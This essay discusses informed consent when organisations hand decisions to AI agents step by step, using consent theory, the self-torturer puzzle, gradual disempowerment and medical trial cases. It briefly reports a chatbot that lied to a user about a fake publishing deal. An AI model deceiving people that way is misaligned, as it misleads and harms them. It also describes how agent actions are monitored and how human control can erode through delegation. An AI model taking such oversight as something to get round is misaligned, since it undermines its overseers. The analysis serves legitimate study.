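# Informed consent to handing decisions to AI when nobody knows where it leads

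## Consent, delegation and deep uncertainty

To consent is to permit something that would otherwise wrong you. Surgeons need consent before they operate, and researchers need it before they test a drug on a volunteer. Most accounts of consent assume that somebody can tell the person, at least roughly, what they are permitting. This assumption is harder to meet when organisations hand decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Organisations usually hand over decisions gradually. They let the system draft, then act on small matters, then on larger ones. At the first step, neither the people who run the organisation nor the people affected by its decisions can say where the delegation will stop.

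### What consent does

Taking a neighbour's camera without asking wrongs the neighbour, but if the neighbour has agreed, the same act is borrowing. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this change the moral magic of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them under a certain description. For example, a patient who agrees to an examination for cancer permits the physician's touch only as an examination.

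Manson explains in *The Scope of Consent* that a patient who consents to being touched keeps the right not to be touched and makes a limited exception to it, for some people to do some things. He distinguishes this personal power from that of an official who grants "building consent" for a new house. The official has to apply planning criteria, and the power belongs to the office, whereas a private person may consent for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim. A board that approves a new system also uses the power of its office, and its approval does not amount to the personal consent of anyone who works there.

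Consent is valid, meaning that it gives permission, when the person is competent, adequately informed and free to refuse. Competence varies with the decision. In Manson's example, a woman with dementia can decide whether to let a neighbour into her house but perhaps not whether to have major surgery. When a condition fails, even clearly worded consent gives no permission. If a man signs away his motorbike under threat of death, taking it is still theft.

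Consent does not have to be fully informed to be valid. Nobody knows every fact about an act they permit, and Manson considers the idea of fully informed consent nonsense. Legal standards differ on how much a doctor must disclose. Lies and deliberate concealment of relevant facts invalidate consent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ignorance of side effects does not if it is purely because the science is at an early stage.

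Philosophers disagree more about what makes someone free to refuse. Most hold that one person coerces another by threatening to leave her seriously worse off than she is, or ought to be, if she refuses. People with no decent alternative are a harder case. Some philosophers regard a poor patient's consent as involuntary if he joins a risky trial because it is his only way to get a life-saving drug. Yet a rich patient who must choose between an unpleasant drug and death has no decent alternative either, and her doctors do nothing wrong in treating her. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer therefore argue that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. By that test, an employer who tells staff to accept a new system or leave may not have their valid consent if they were entitled to keep their jobs on the old terms.

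### How far a consent reaches

The scope of a consent is the set of acts and consequences it covers. Manson describes it as open but bounded. A woman who lends her car does not know which route the driver will take, and the driver does not need her permission for each turn, but the loan does not extend to her house. Similarly, a person who gives blood to a research collection can permit studies that nobody has yet designed without permitting the collection to sell the data or pass it to the police.

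On Manson's account, the boundary depends on the background norms, which settle what needs permission at all, and on what the person intends to permit. In his test case, a patient agrees to a blood test without knowing that the syringe was made in Scotland. Her ignorance does not matter, because no norm forbids Scottish syringes. Now suppose she has a horror of Scottish goods touching her skin and could easily say so, but keeps quiet. For theorists who hold that consent is a state of mind, the clinician who uses the syringe wrongs her, though perhaps blamelessly. Others hold that consent, like a promise, needs an outward act, so a condition she could have voiced but did not is no part of it. Tom Dougherty, in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, holds that scope depends on evidence about how one should interpret the consent.

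The dispute seldom arises in daily life because people share so much background. Someone who agrees to a kiss need not add that their consent will lapse if the other person first goes on a week's holiday. Manson's rule of thumb is that anyone who wants something unusual should say so. The rule works less well for a new technology, because there is no settled practice and neither side knows what counts as unusual.

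### Three grades of ignorance

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Somebody who buys one of two hundred raffle tickets faces risk, because she knows her exact chance of winning but not whether she will win. People can insure against a bad result when they know the probabilities. When they do not, Knight thought, they have to rely on judgement, which some people have more of than others.

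A tenant who hears that her rent may go up is in the second condition. She can list the possible outcomes (the rent rises, stays the same or falls) and assign a probability to each. But she has no count of tickets to base those probabilities on, and a friend who has heard the same news may reasonably choose different ones.

Public policy has many larger versions of her problem, which researchers study under the name of deep uncertainty. In deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. RAND, an American research institute, uses the same three-part definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Two people may share every forecast and still be in deep uncertainty because they disagree about what would count as a good result. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the field, adds that deep uncertainty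 often involves decisions that people make over time while the system responds to them.

Experts usually contribute to such decisions by making predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under deep uncertainty predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. If he is right, a confident forecast may be a poor way to inform people who are being asked for consent. A list of possible outcomes without probabilities could inform them better.

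The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete. This third condition is unawareness, which means not having thought of an outcome at all, as opposed to thinking of it without knowing its probability. *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study by Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of a tenant so busy with the rent that it has never occurred to her that the owner might sell the flat. They count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not, in the situation and without further evidence or reflection, factor it into her decision. This test covers both early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, and people who have merely forgotten something familiar.

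Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow. In expansion, a person gains a possibility that fits none of those on her list, as when the tenant realises that the owner might sell. In refinement, the possibilities she already had split into finer ones, as when she realises that interest rates might change, which would affect what it costs her to buy a flat instead. In both cases she can predict that she will think of something new, though not what it will be, and people learn from experience which situations produce such surprises. Steele and Stefánsson's prime example is radical technological change. When scientists in the late 1960s sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not foresee pocket-sized computers with access to nearly everything humanity knows.

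Steele and Stefánsson think a person who knows that her list of possibilities is incomplete can still reason about it. She can add an entry for "something I have left out" and give it a rough probability and a rough value. They apply this to a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker may prefer the plan under every contingency she can name and still turn it down, because the unnamed entry looks bad enough to outweigh the rest. They answer the objection that nobody can value an outcome they cannot describe by saying that people do so routinely. Part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of coming across artists one has never heard of, and people still manage to compare going with staying at home. Such comparisons are therefore possible, although two careful people may give the unnamed entry very different probabilities and values.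 For consent, this means that someone who refuses a new technology is not irrational just because she cannot name the harm she fears.

### Delegation, and what makes it a path

Delegation means giving another agent authority to decide or act on one's behalf. A patient who consents to an operation permits a described act, while one who tells the surgeon to do whatever seems best also lets the surgeon choose the act. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such broad delegation. They more readily accept a patient asking the doctor to decide until further notice, since the patient can take the decision back. Some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, seem impossible to waive even if the holder wants to. Similarly, voters delegate a great deal to representatives but may not sign away the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of which decisions institutions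 should let patients delegate "complex and under-explored".

In these cases the person who delegates also bears the result. In an organisation, these are often different people. When management delegates one of its own tasks, staff and customers live with the result. Whether management had the authority to delegate is therefore a separate question from whether staff and customers consented.

A delegation path is a series of delegations in which each step changes which further steps are available or attractive. A roulette bet differs because the odds are fixed in advance and betting does not change them. An unforeseen result does not turn a single act into a path either. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus and never thinks that the moth might become a pest itself. (In the 1920s Australian episode behind the example, the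 moth did control the cactus.) Her ignorance is serious, but it concerns the effects of a single release. An AI agent may well also advise on what to delegate next, or supply the figures that other people use to decide.

### A hospital hands over its decisions

The following example is invented. A hospital group hands work to AI agents in five steps:

1. The agents draft the staff rosters, which ward managers then issue.
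2. The agents issue the rosters themselves.
3. The agents hire staff and buy supplies.
4. The agents set the budgets of the departments.
5. The agents propose the targets by which the group judges all of this.

Before step 1, the group truthfully explains the drafting to its staff and asks whether they agree, which they do. Nobody mentions the other four steps, because nobody has planned them, and nobody asks the patients anything.

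Each step makes the next more likely. Managers who hardly ever change a draft will wonder why they still read them. Once the agents issue the rosters, they hold the best records of where the wards are short of staff, which is a reason to let them hire. Wages and supplies make up much of what a department spends, so handing over the budget is then a small further step. At step 5, the agents help set the standard by which people judge whether the whole arrangement has gone well. All of this can happen without any agent having a hidden aim, if managers base each handover on figures that the agents produce.

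All three grades of ignorance are present at step 1. The group can measure how often the agents' drafts leave a shift short by testing the agents on past months. It can foresee that managers may one day stop checking, but it can't estimate how likely that is. And perhaps nobody in the group has considered that the agents could come to propose the targets.

Suppose that a nurse says yes at step 1 and silently assumes that her manager will read every roster. Her consent doesn't cover step 2 on any of the theories above, since the group asked only about drafts. The theories differ on whether it covers a manager issuing the drafts unread. If consent is a state of mind, the group now acts without her consent, but if consent requires an outward act, her unspoken condition doesn't count, provided that she could have voiced it. For Dougherty, much would depend on how the announcement described the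 manager's role.

A hospital group may not need each employee's consent to hand decisions to an AI. Employers already draw up rosters under contracts that staff have signed, and governments change traffic rules without asking each driver. But it is unclear whether a contract signed years earlier covers an AI that hires staff and sets ward budgets.

It is unclear what, if anything, the people affected agreed to at step 1. They may have agreed only to the drafting, in which case the group has no permission from them for the other four steps. Or they may have agreed to the drafting and whatever reasonably follows from it, in which case somebody has to say where "reasonably" ends. Volunteers can validly consent to take an experimental drug although nobody yet knows its side effects, which seems to favour the broader reading. But those volunteers know what the researchers will do to them, while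 the nurse has no description of the later acts.

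## Why agreeing to each step is not agreeing to the whole path

Suppose the hospital group goes back to the nurse before each of its five steps, describes that step accurately and lets her refuse. She agrees five times, each time comparing the next step only with the one before. The group then has her permission for every step, but nobody has asked whether she would exchange the hospital she started in for one run largely by AI agents, and she might have said no.

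If she agrees to all five steps, no single step wrongs her. But the group still can't honestly defend the finished arrangement by saying that its staff chose it, even though the arrangement consists only of those steps. And if managers had all five steps in mind from the start, and split them up because staff would have refused the package, they deliberately concealed a relevant fact at step 1, so even her first consent was invalid.

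### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn published the puzzle of the self-torturer in 1990. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a man wears an electrical device with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each setting adds so little current that he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. He can feel the difference between distant ones, and some settings are excruciating. Once a week he may try them all before returning to his current setting and deciding whether to go up by one. If he does, he gets $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

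At setting 0, he can get $10,000 for turning the dial up one setting. He won't feel the change, so he turns it. He faces the same choice at every setting after that. If he always takes the money, then after 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and lives in agony. He would gladly give all of it back to return to 0.

His preferences form a loop. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such loops, but each of his preferences looks ordinary.

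Each of the man's consents is valid. He is competent, he is free to refuse every week, and he is better informed than any patient, since he can feel the worst setting before he first turns the dial. Yet he never agreed to trade a painless life for agony and $10 million, and he would have refused that offer. More information about each step would not have prevented this outcome.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are really alike for him. They imagine a trial period in which he describes the pain at each setting many times. Because he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, how often he uses each description must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. This difference is evidence that the next setting is slightly more painful, and at some point the extra pain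 should outweigh the extra money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that a person may care only about how she feels now, and that statistics about her descriptions don't create a difference she can feel. They also give a case to which the proposal doesn't apply. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a cancer, the choice about the next cigarette is the same each time, so no cigarette marks the point at which smoking stops being worth it.

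### Stopping by plan

Quinn answered that the man needs some resoluteness. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 15, where he has $150,000 and feels little. When he gets there, setting 16 will look better because it brings another $10,000. On Quinn's principle, a person should still keep to a reasonable strategy if he correctly anticipated all the later facts when he adopted it, including what he would prefer by then. The man foresaw that 16 would tempt him, so the temptation gives him no new reason to go on. Michael Bratman reaches a similar result by asking how a planner will view the plan at the end. If the attraction of one more setting is enough to change the plan at 15, it will be enough at every later setting too, and the man will regret where he ends up.

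Tenenbaum and Raffman call the man's aim of living without great pain a "vague project", one that he doesn't complete at any definite moment. No single turn of the dial ruins it, but a thousand turns do. So anyone with such a project has reason to stop somewhere, even if no setting is uniquely right.

A group can get into the same position even when its members have no conflict of interest, as Chrisoula Andreou (2006) argued about pollution. A community that values both its health and a luxury that pollutes can always justify another month of the luxury, because one month makes no significant difference to anyone's health, even though many years of it do.

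Planning in advance is harder for the hospital group than for the self-torturer. He can plan to stop at setting 15 because he has already felt every setting. When the agents draft their first roster, nobody in the group has tried any of the later arrangements, so the group can't correctly anticipate how they will turn out. It could still commit to a cruder plan, such as taking no third step until it has studied the effects of the first two.

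### Opting, converting and drifting

The self-torturer at least knows that he is on a path. In *Opting* (1984/85) and again in *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described people who don't know this. By contrast, someone opts, in her sense, when they knowingly make an irreversible choice that will transform their beliefs and values. They remain aware of the alternative they rejected and may judge their life by it. Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, may be an example.

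Converting changes a person just as deeply, but the convert feels that he has no choice, and he usually condemns the life he leaves behind. A drifter knows that he is making choices but doesn't see any of them as big. He can tell only in retrospect that a series of small steps determined the course of his life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people locked into a career or a marriage that they never definitely decided on.

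A drifter can give valid consent at every step, because nobody forces him and he may know all about the step in front of him. An informed spectator may see where the steps lead even when the drifter doesn't, and Ullmann-Margalit thinks that the drifter is sometimes deceiving himself in such cases. But a spectator who is also asking for his consent, as an employer might be, is at fault too.

Ullmann-Margalit left out decisions that officials make in an institutional role and that mainly affect other people, so her terms don't apply directly to a hospital board. They fit the staff well enough. A ward manager who stops building rosters and later stops hiring may find after some years that she has a different profession from the one she trained for, though she never chose to change.

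*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system ranks the paths open to a person or recommends a profession, and the person accepts, applies or fails to appeal. This looks like a decision to an observer and may feel like one to her. But the system has already presented one path as the realistic or responsible one, on terms she can't easily examine. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, in which people still appear to choose but are drifting or converting. It can happen even to someone who has plenty of options and feels no pressure.

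One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. A lie like that would invalidate consent under any theory of consent. The other case is closer to drift, because nobody has lied to the person involved. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while the same technology is changing the entry-level jobs the training prepares her for.

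Ji's argument is conceptual, and the two cases don't show how common the effect is. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets also shape what people want, so the argument depends on the claim that AI turns a slow and open process of forming one's aims into a fast and closed one. This is more plausible for people with few other advisers, whom Ji considers most at risk, than for someone who treats the AI's advice as one opinion among several. Ji also describes converting as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit described a feeling of having no choice. The difference matters because coercion invalidates consent and a strong sense of calling does not.

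### The hospital example in numbers

Steps that each look good can add up to a bad result even when nobody's preferences are circular. In an example with invented numbers, each of the hospital group's five steps brings a visible gain of 2 units, and *k* steps together cause a loss of 0.5*k*² units. All values are totals over the planning horizon, starting from 0. The loss each step adds becomes visible only two steps later.

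| Steps taken | Total gain | Joint loss | Net value | Total visible so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 5.5 |

In the formula for the loss, each step adds 0.5 by itself, and every pair of steps adds another 1 because the two interact. If an agent misjudges what a ward needs, it issues a poor roster, which a manager can correct. But if agents also hire based on those rosters and set budgets based on the hiring, the mistake spreads to the hiring and the budgets. Five steps make ten pairs, so the joint loss is 2.5 plus 10, or 12.5.

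Step 2 is the best place to stop. But a reviewer who looks at each step by itself will find a gain of 2 and a loss of 0.5 every time, and will approve all five. Those assessments add up to a net gain of 7.5, while the actual result is a net loss of 2.5. The reviewer may have judged each step correctly, because the difference of 10 comes entirely from the interactions between steps.

The delay hides the problem for longer. After step 4 the visible total is at its highest, although the real net value has fallen to 0. Even a cautious group that expects each new step to bring a loss as large as the latest one to appear would take all five steps. That loss is 0.5 before step 4 and 1.5 before step 5, both less than the gain of 2. The loss of 2.5 from step 3 appears only after step 5, when no steps are left to refuse.

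The self-torturer would have needed resolve to stop, but the hospital staff would not. If they had seen the net values at the start, they could have agreed to two steps and refused the rest. No honest description of a single step would have given them that information.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could go down such a path. Firms, governments and individuals replace human work and judgement with AI, each for sensible local reasons, until people have little influence over the systems they depend on. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, whereas most AI risk scenarios involve a sudden loss of control or deliberate misuse.

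The argument starts from how people now keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what they want. They exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from these systems being unable to function without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because somebody needs their work.

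Replacing people weakens both kinds of influence. A strike has little force if the employer can do without the strikers, and an industry that people refuse to join on moral grounds can use AI workers instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. In culture, AI could take over artistic creation and even companionship. It could also give states unprecedented influence over what people think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. People cannot count on one system to protect them from another, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money to shape policy and public opinion.

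Kulveit and colleagues also explain why each step makes the next more attractive. Firms that keep strict human oversight risk losing business to firms that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes the handover more likely. At the hospital, for example, young managers might no longer bother to learn rostering.

A nurse at the hospital who regrets step 5 can threaten to leave, and the threat carries weight as long as the hospital needs nurses. In the societal version, people lose this kind of leverage by the time they have most reason to use it, so the lack of an effective objection at that point doesn't show that they agree.

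The usual objection is that earlier technologies also displaced workers and left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, so people could move to more complex work. AI, they argue, may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. That is a reason not to rely on the historical pattern, though it doesn't show that the pattern will break.

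Ownership is a harder problem for the argument, because people who no longer work could still own shares or receive a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such people might remain well off, but still expect their role in economic decisions to shrink. It isn't obvious that it must, since shareholders who do no work for a company can still vote out its directors, and pensioners vote in elections. The main dispute is whether such rights would remain effective in an economy that no longer needs human labour, and there is no precedent to settle it.

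Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system reliably do what its users want is not enough. Such systems might warn people in time, but anyone who acted on the warning would still lose out to competitors. This argument is weaker where a government can bind all the competitors at once. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of several AI companies had urged a slower pace of development, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for regulation. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. So people did notice the problem, contrary to the bleakest reading of the scenario, but they did not agree on what to do.

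### One measured path

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research and development it delegates to its AI system, Claude. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figures come from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AI playing no part to AI finding a problem, developing and testing a solution and deploying it with no human involved. "Leads" is the fifth level, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at that level or the one below, where the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. Anthropic has not reached the top level in any area it measured.

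These figures are Anthropic's own. The index is a prototype based on internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The reliability of the rise from February to August depends on how consistently those models applied the same standard in both months. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of its staff's use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the index, but it is a reason to want an outside check. Anthropic says it will bring in independent evaluators.

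What human supervision means at this scale also needs explaining. In August, around 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The monitoring also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a human. Employees also supervise the tasks they assign.

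On the hospital's scale, Anthropic has not reached step 5, where the agents propose the targets. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the company published in June 2026, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. The essay compares this to a career in which new employees fix a button that someone else has found to be broken, more experienced ones investigate why a network is slow, and the most senior decide what is worth working on.

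Anthropic itself is not drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because it knows that the decision is a big one. It has said publicly that the trend could make increasingly capable systems harder to understand or control. The figures are more useful as evidence of speed. If some harm from this kind of delegation takes a year to appear, a company that goes from under 1% to 26% in six months will have delegated much more before it learns of the harm.

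### When steps teach

There is a good case for breaking a big decision into small steps. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this is reasonable, provided that each step is reversible. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from abroad can first teach there for a term. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* recommends the same strategy for choices that are hard to undo and calls it testing the waters. The hospital may well learn more from a month of drafted rosters than from any forecast.

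Such learning can repair consent if it comes before the next decision. The cautious group, for example, refuses a further step as soon as the latest visible loss exceeds 2. If losses showed at once, it would stop after step 3 with a net value of 1.5. With a delay of one step, it stops after step 4 with a net value of 0, and with a delay of two, it completes step 5 and has a net loss of 2.5. If it could undo steps without loss, it could go back to step 2 in all three cases, but leaving an arrangement usually causes some loss.

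The group may also be able to wait. If a step takes three months and its losses take six to appear, a six-month pause after each step will reveal them before the next decision. Waiting doesn't help when only a further step reveals the loss. For example, ward managers may have forgotten how to build a roster, and nobody will find out until the agents' budget forces a ward to close and someone has to reassign its nurses by hand.

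On some paths, a group learns very little even if it moves slowly. Suppose each purchase order an agent places has one chance in 10,000 of being a ruinous mistake, independently of the others. The group has a 90% chance of seeing no ruinous mistake in the first 1,000 orders, and a 63% chance of at least one in the first 10,000. A clean record after 1,000 orders would therefore be a poor reason to hand over more decisions. What the group learns is also unreliable if it comes from the agents themselves, as it does once the agents propose the targets.

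When the group has learned something, it should ask the staff a different question. If it asks only about step 4, they will again compare one step with the next, as the self-torturer does. It could instead ask them to compare the present arrangement with the original one and say whether they would keep it, stop there or go back. Their agreement would then be consent to the whole arrangement, but only from that day on.

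A path that nobody chose may still turn out well. Ji grants that people can come to be satisfied with a life they drifted into, and a note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because parenthood had made his friends boring. When he did have a child, he became boring too, but he was happy. His values had changed, so it is hard to say whether his earlier or later judgment should count. If the numbers in the table were different, the hospital at step 5 might also be better for everyone in it. That would give the staff a reason to agree to it now, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed before. A surgeon who removes an appendix without consent still wrongs the patient, even if it would have burst a year later.

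## What medicine discloses when the outcome is unknown

Surgeons know more than their patients about what can go wrong in an operation, and courts have had to decide how much of this doctors must disclose. Judges have used two standards, the first based on what a responsible body of doctors would tell the patient and the second on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Some American courts moved to the second standard in the 1970s, most famously in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2015.

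### Which risks a doctor must mention

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a birth in 1999. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes. Babies of diabetic mothers tend to have broad shoulders, which get stuck in 9–10% of births. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, although she had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought a serious injury very unlikely, and said in evidence that if she warned diabetic patients they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He was short of oxygen for the 12 minutes it took to free him, and he has cerebral palsy.

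The obstetrician had done nothing wrong by the doctors' standard, since other specialists defended her practice, and the Scottish courts found for the health board. The Supreme Court rejected that standard. It reasoned that doctors need medical skill to know the risks of an operation, but not to decide whether the patient should hear about them. Doctors may differ on that decision simply because some respect their patients more than others do. A doctor must now take reasonable care that the patient knows of any material risk and any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

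A lot depended on how the judges described the risk. The Scottish courts looked at the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was small, at about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and less for cerebral palsy. The Supreme Court looked at the chance of the shoulders getting stuck, which is an emergency for the mother even if the baby comes to no harm. The hospital group has the same choice when it hands its rosters to AI agents. It can tell staff how often a draft roster leaves a shift short, or only how often a patient comes to harm as a result, which will sound much more reassuring.

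Both standards start from a list of risks drawn up by doctors, but they differ over who decides which risks the patient hears about. The court added that a percentage alone can't settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit and what the alternatives are. Nobody can weigh these factors for a harm that nobody has thought of.

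The patient's standard might still cover part of the problem. A reasonable person may think it matters that no human has ever taken a drug, or that its safety tests were brief. A doctor can report such facts even when she can't name the risks. This goes further than the judgment, which concerns known risks of injury from treatment, but it follows the same reasoning. At step 1, the hospital group can tell the nurse that it hasn't decided where to stop, even though it can't describe steps it hasn't planned.

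### What the research rules say about unknown risks

Researchers face unknown risks more often than surgeons do, because the purpose of a trial is to find out what a drug does. In the United States, the federal regulations on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, include two statements for the consent form that address such risks. In one, researchers warn participants that the treatment may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). In the other, they promise to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. Neither statement is compulsory in every study. The current text of a parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations calls for them "when appropriate".

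A volunteer learns from the warning that the list of risks is incomplete, but not how hard anyone has looked for further risks or how bad they could be. A company could truthfully print the same sentence on the forms for a new version of an old painkiller and for a drug unlike any before it. The warning resembles the entry for "something I have left out" that Steele and Stefánsson recommend, but without even a rough probability or value.

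The promise to share new findings is more useful, because it creates a duty that lasts after the volunteer has signed. The FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, guidance from the American drug regulator, also describes consent as a process that often continues after signing. But the promise helps only if the researchers notice the finding in time for the volunteer to act on it. If a single dose has already made him ill, learning that it was dangerous is of little use. The promise also doesn't specify how closely anyone will watch for such findings.

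The revised Common Rule adds a reasonable-person standard and requires researchers to present key information first, according to a guide from Clark University. Both changes should help volunteers find what matters in a long consent form, but neither adds to what the researchers know.

### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, six healthy men in London nearly died in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody. TeGenero was developing it to treat rheumatoid arthritis and possibly a type of leukaemia. The antibody activated T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response, by binding to a target found on nearly all T cells of the main type. In rodents, it had mostly activated regulatory T cells, which restrain the others, and TeGenero expected the same in people.

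The trial was to recruit 32 volunteers in four groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. Monkeys had shown no signs of illness at up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the first group received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. A contract research company, Parexel, ran the trial in its own unit at Northwick Park Hospital and paid each volunteer £2,000, a sum the ethics committee considered unusually high.

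The first infusion began at 8:00 on 13 March, and another volunteer followed every ten minutes. By 9:00 all six men had the drug in their blood. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Fever, vomiting and falling blood pressure followed, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill with lung and kidney damage. They had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many inflammatory signals that they damage the patient's organs. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

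The information sheet had warned the men of risks "currently unforeseen". According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), it also said that animals had shown no significant side effects, but that animal results are not a precise guide to humans. It did not say that an earlier antibody acting on T cells had caused a cytokine storm, or what could happen if the drug activated the wrong T cells in humans. The men learned that dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons", but as far as the Society could tell, nobody told them that six of the eight would get the drug.

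The first version of the sheet listed cytokine release as a possible side effect, but the second dropped the term. The ethics committee had asked for a simpler text, which may explain the change, though the Society doesn't say so. The Alliance for Human Research Protection (2006), an American advocacy group, obtained a side-effects page that mentioned cytokine release but described it as a hive-like allergic reaction. It is unclear which wording the volunteers saw, but neither would have prepared them for organ failure.

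TeGenero's technical brochure for the trial doctors mentioned a possible cytokine storm and called for "appropriate counter-measures", without saying what these were. A letter to the ethics committee on the company's headed paper described the risk as low but impossible to exclude completely. The experts had therefore identified the worst outcome from the start, but the second version of the sheet did not mention it and instead had a general sentence about unforeseen risks.

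### Did the consent fail, or the protocol?

The consent was at least defective, because the company knew a relevant fact that the men were not told. BioEdge's *Consent form for drug trial disaster flawed, say critics* reports that critics also objected to the form's appeal to the volunteers' need for cash and its threat to withhold payment if they left early. But a man who had read about cytokine storms and still volunteered would have become just as ill, because better consent would not have made the drug any safer.

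The protocol determined how many people were harmed. All six men had back pain within 95 minutes of their infusions, so waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have revealed the problem while only one man was ill. The gaps were ten minutes, so five men had received the drug by 8:50, the earliest the first man could have reported a headache. The regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the gaps.

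The Royal Statistical Society held that it is not enough for a company to share everything it knows, since it might know very little because it has made little effort to find out. The Society used two imaginary researchers to illustrate the difference between kinds of ignorance. Jones is certain that a drug gives each volunteer a 0.9% chance of a bad reaction. Smith is 99% sure the chance is only 0.1%, but he sees a 1% possibility that the drug is very dangerous and the chance is 80%. Smith's overall figure for one volunteer is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8, which is also about 0.9%.

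If the first volunteer reacts badly, Jones doesn't change his mind. Smith now thinks it 89% likely that the drug is the dangerous kind (0.008 divided by 0.009), so his estimate of the second volunteer's risk rises to 71%. The last row of this table extends the Society's example to six volunteers.

| | Jones | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| One volunteer reacts badly | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| The second does, if the first did | 0.9% | 71% |
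| All six do, if dosed together | about 1 in 2 trillion | about 1 in 380 |

An information sheet that gave the risk as 0.9% would be accurate for both researchers. For Smith, it would omit the fact that matters most to the trial's design, that he could learn almost everything from a single result. This gives him a strong reason to dose one person and wait, whereas Jones would learn nothing from waiting. In the Society's view, Smith also has a duty to do any laboratory work that could settle the question without using people.

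The hospital group resembles Smith. If one ward's rosters go badly wrong, the agents probably have the same fault on every other ward. The group should therefore try the agents on one ward before using them on twenty, even if it has told staff about the risk.

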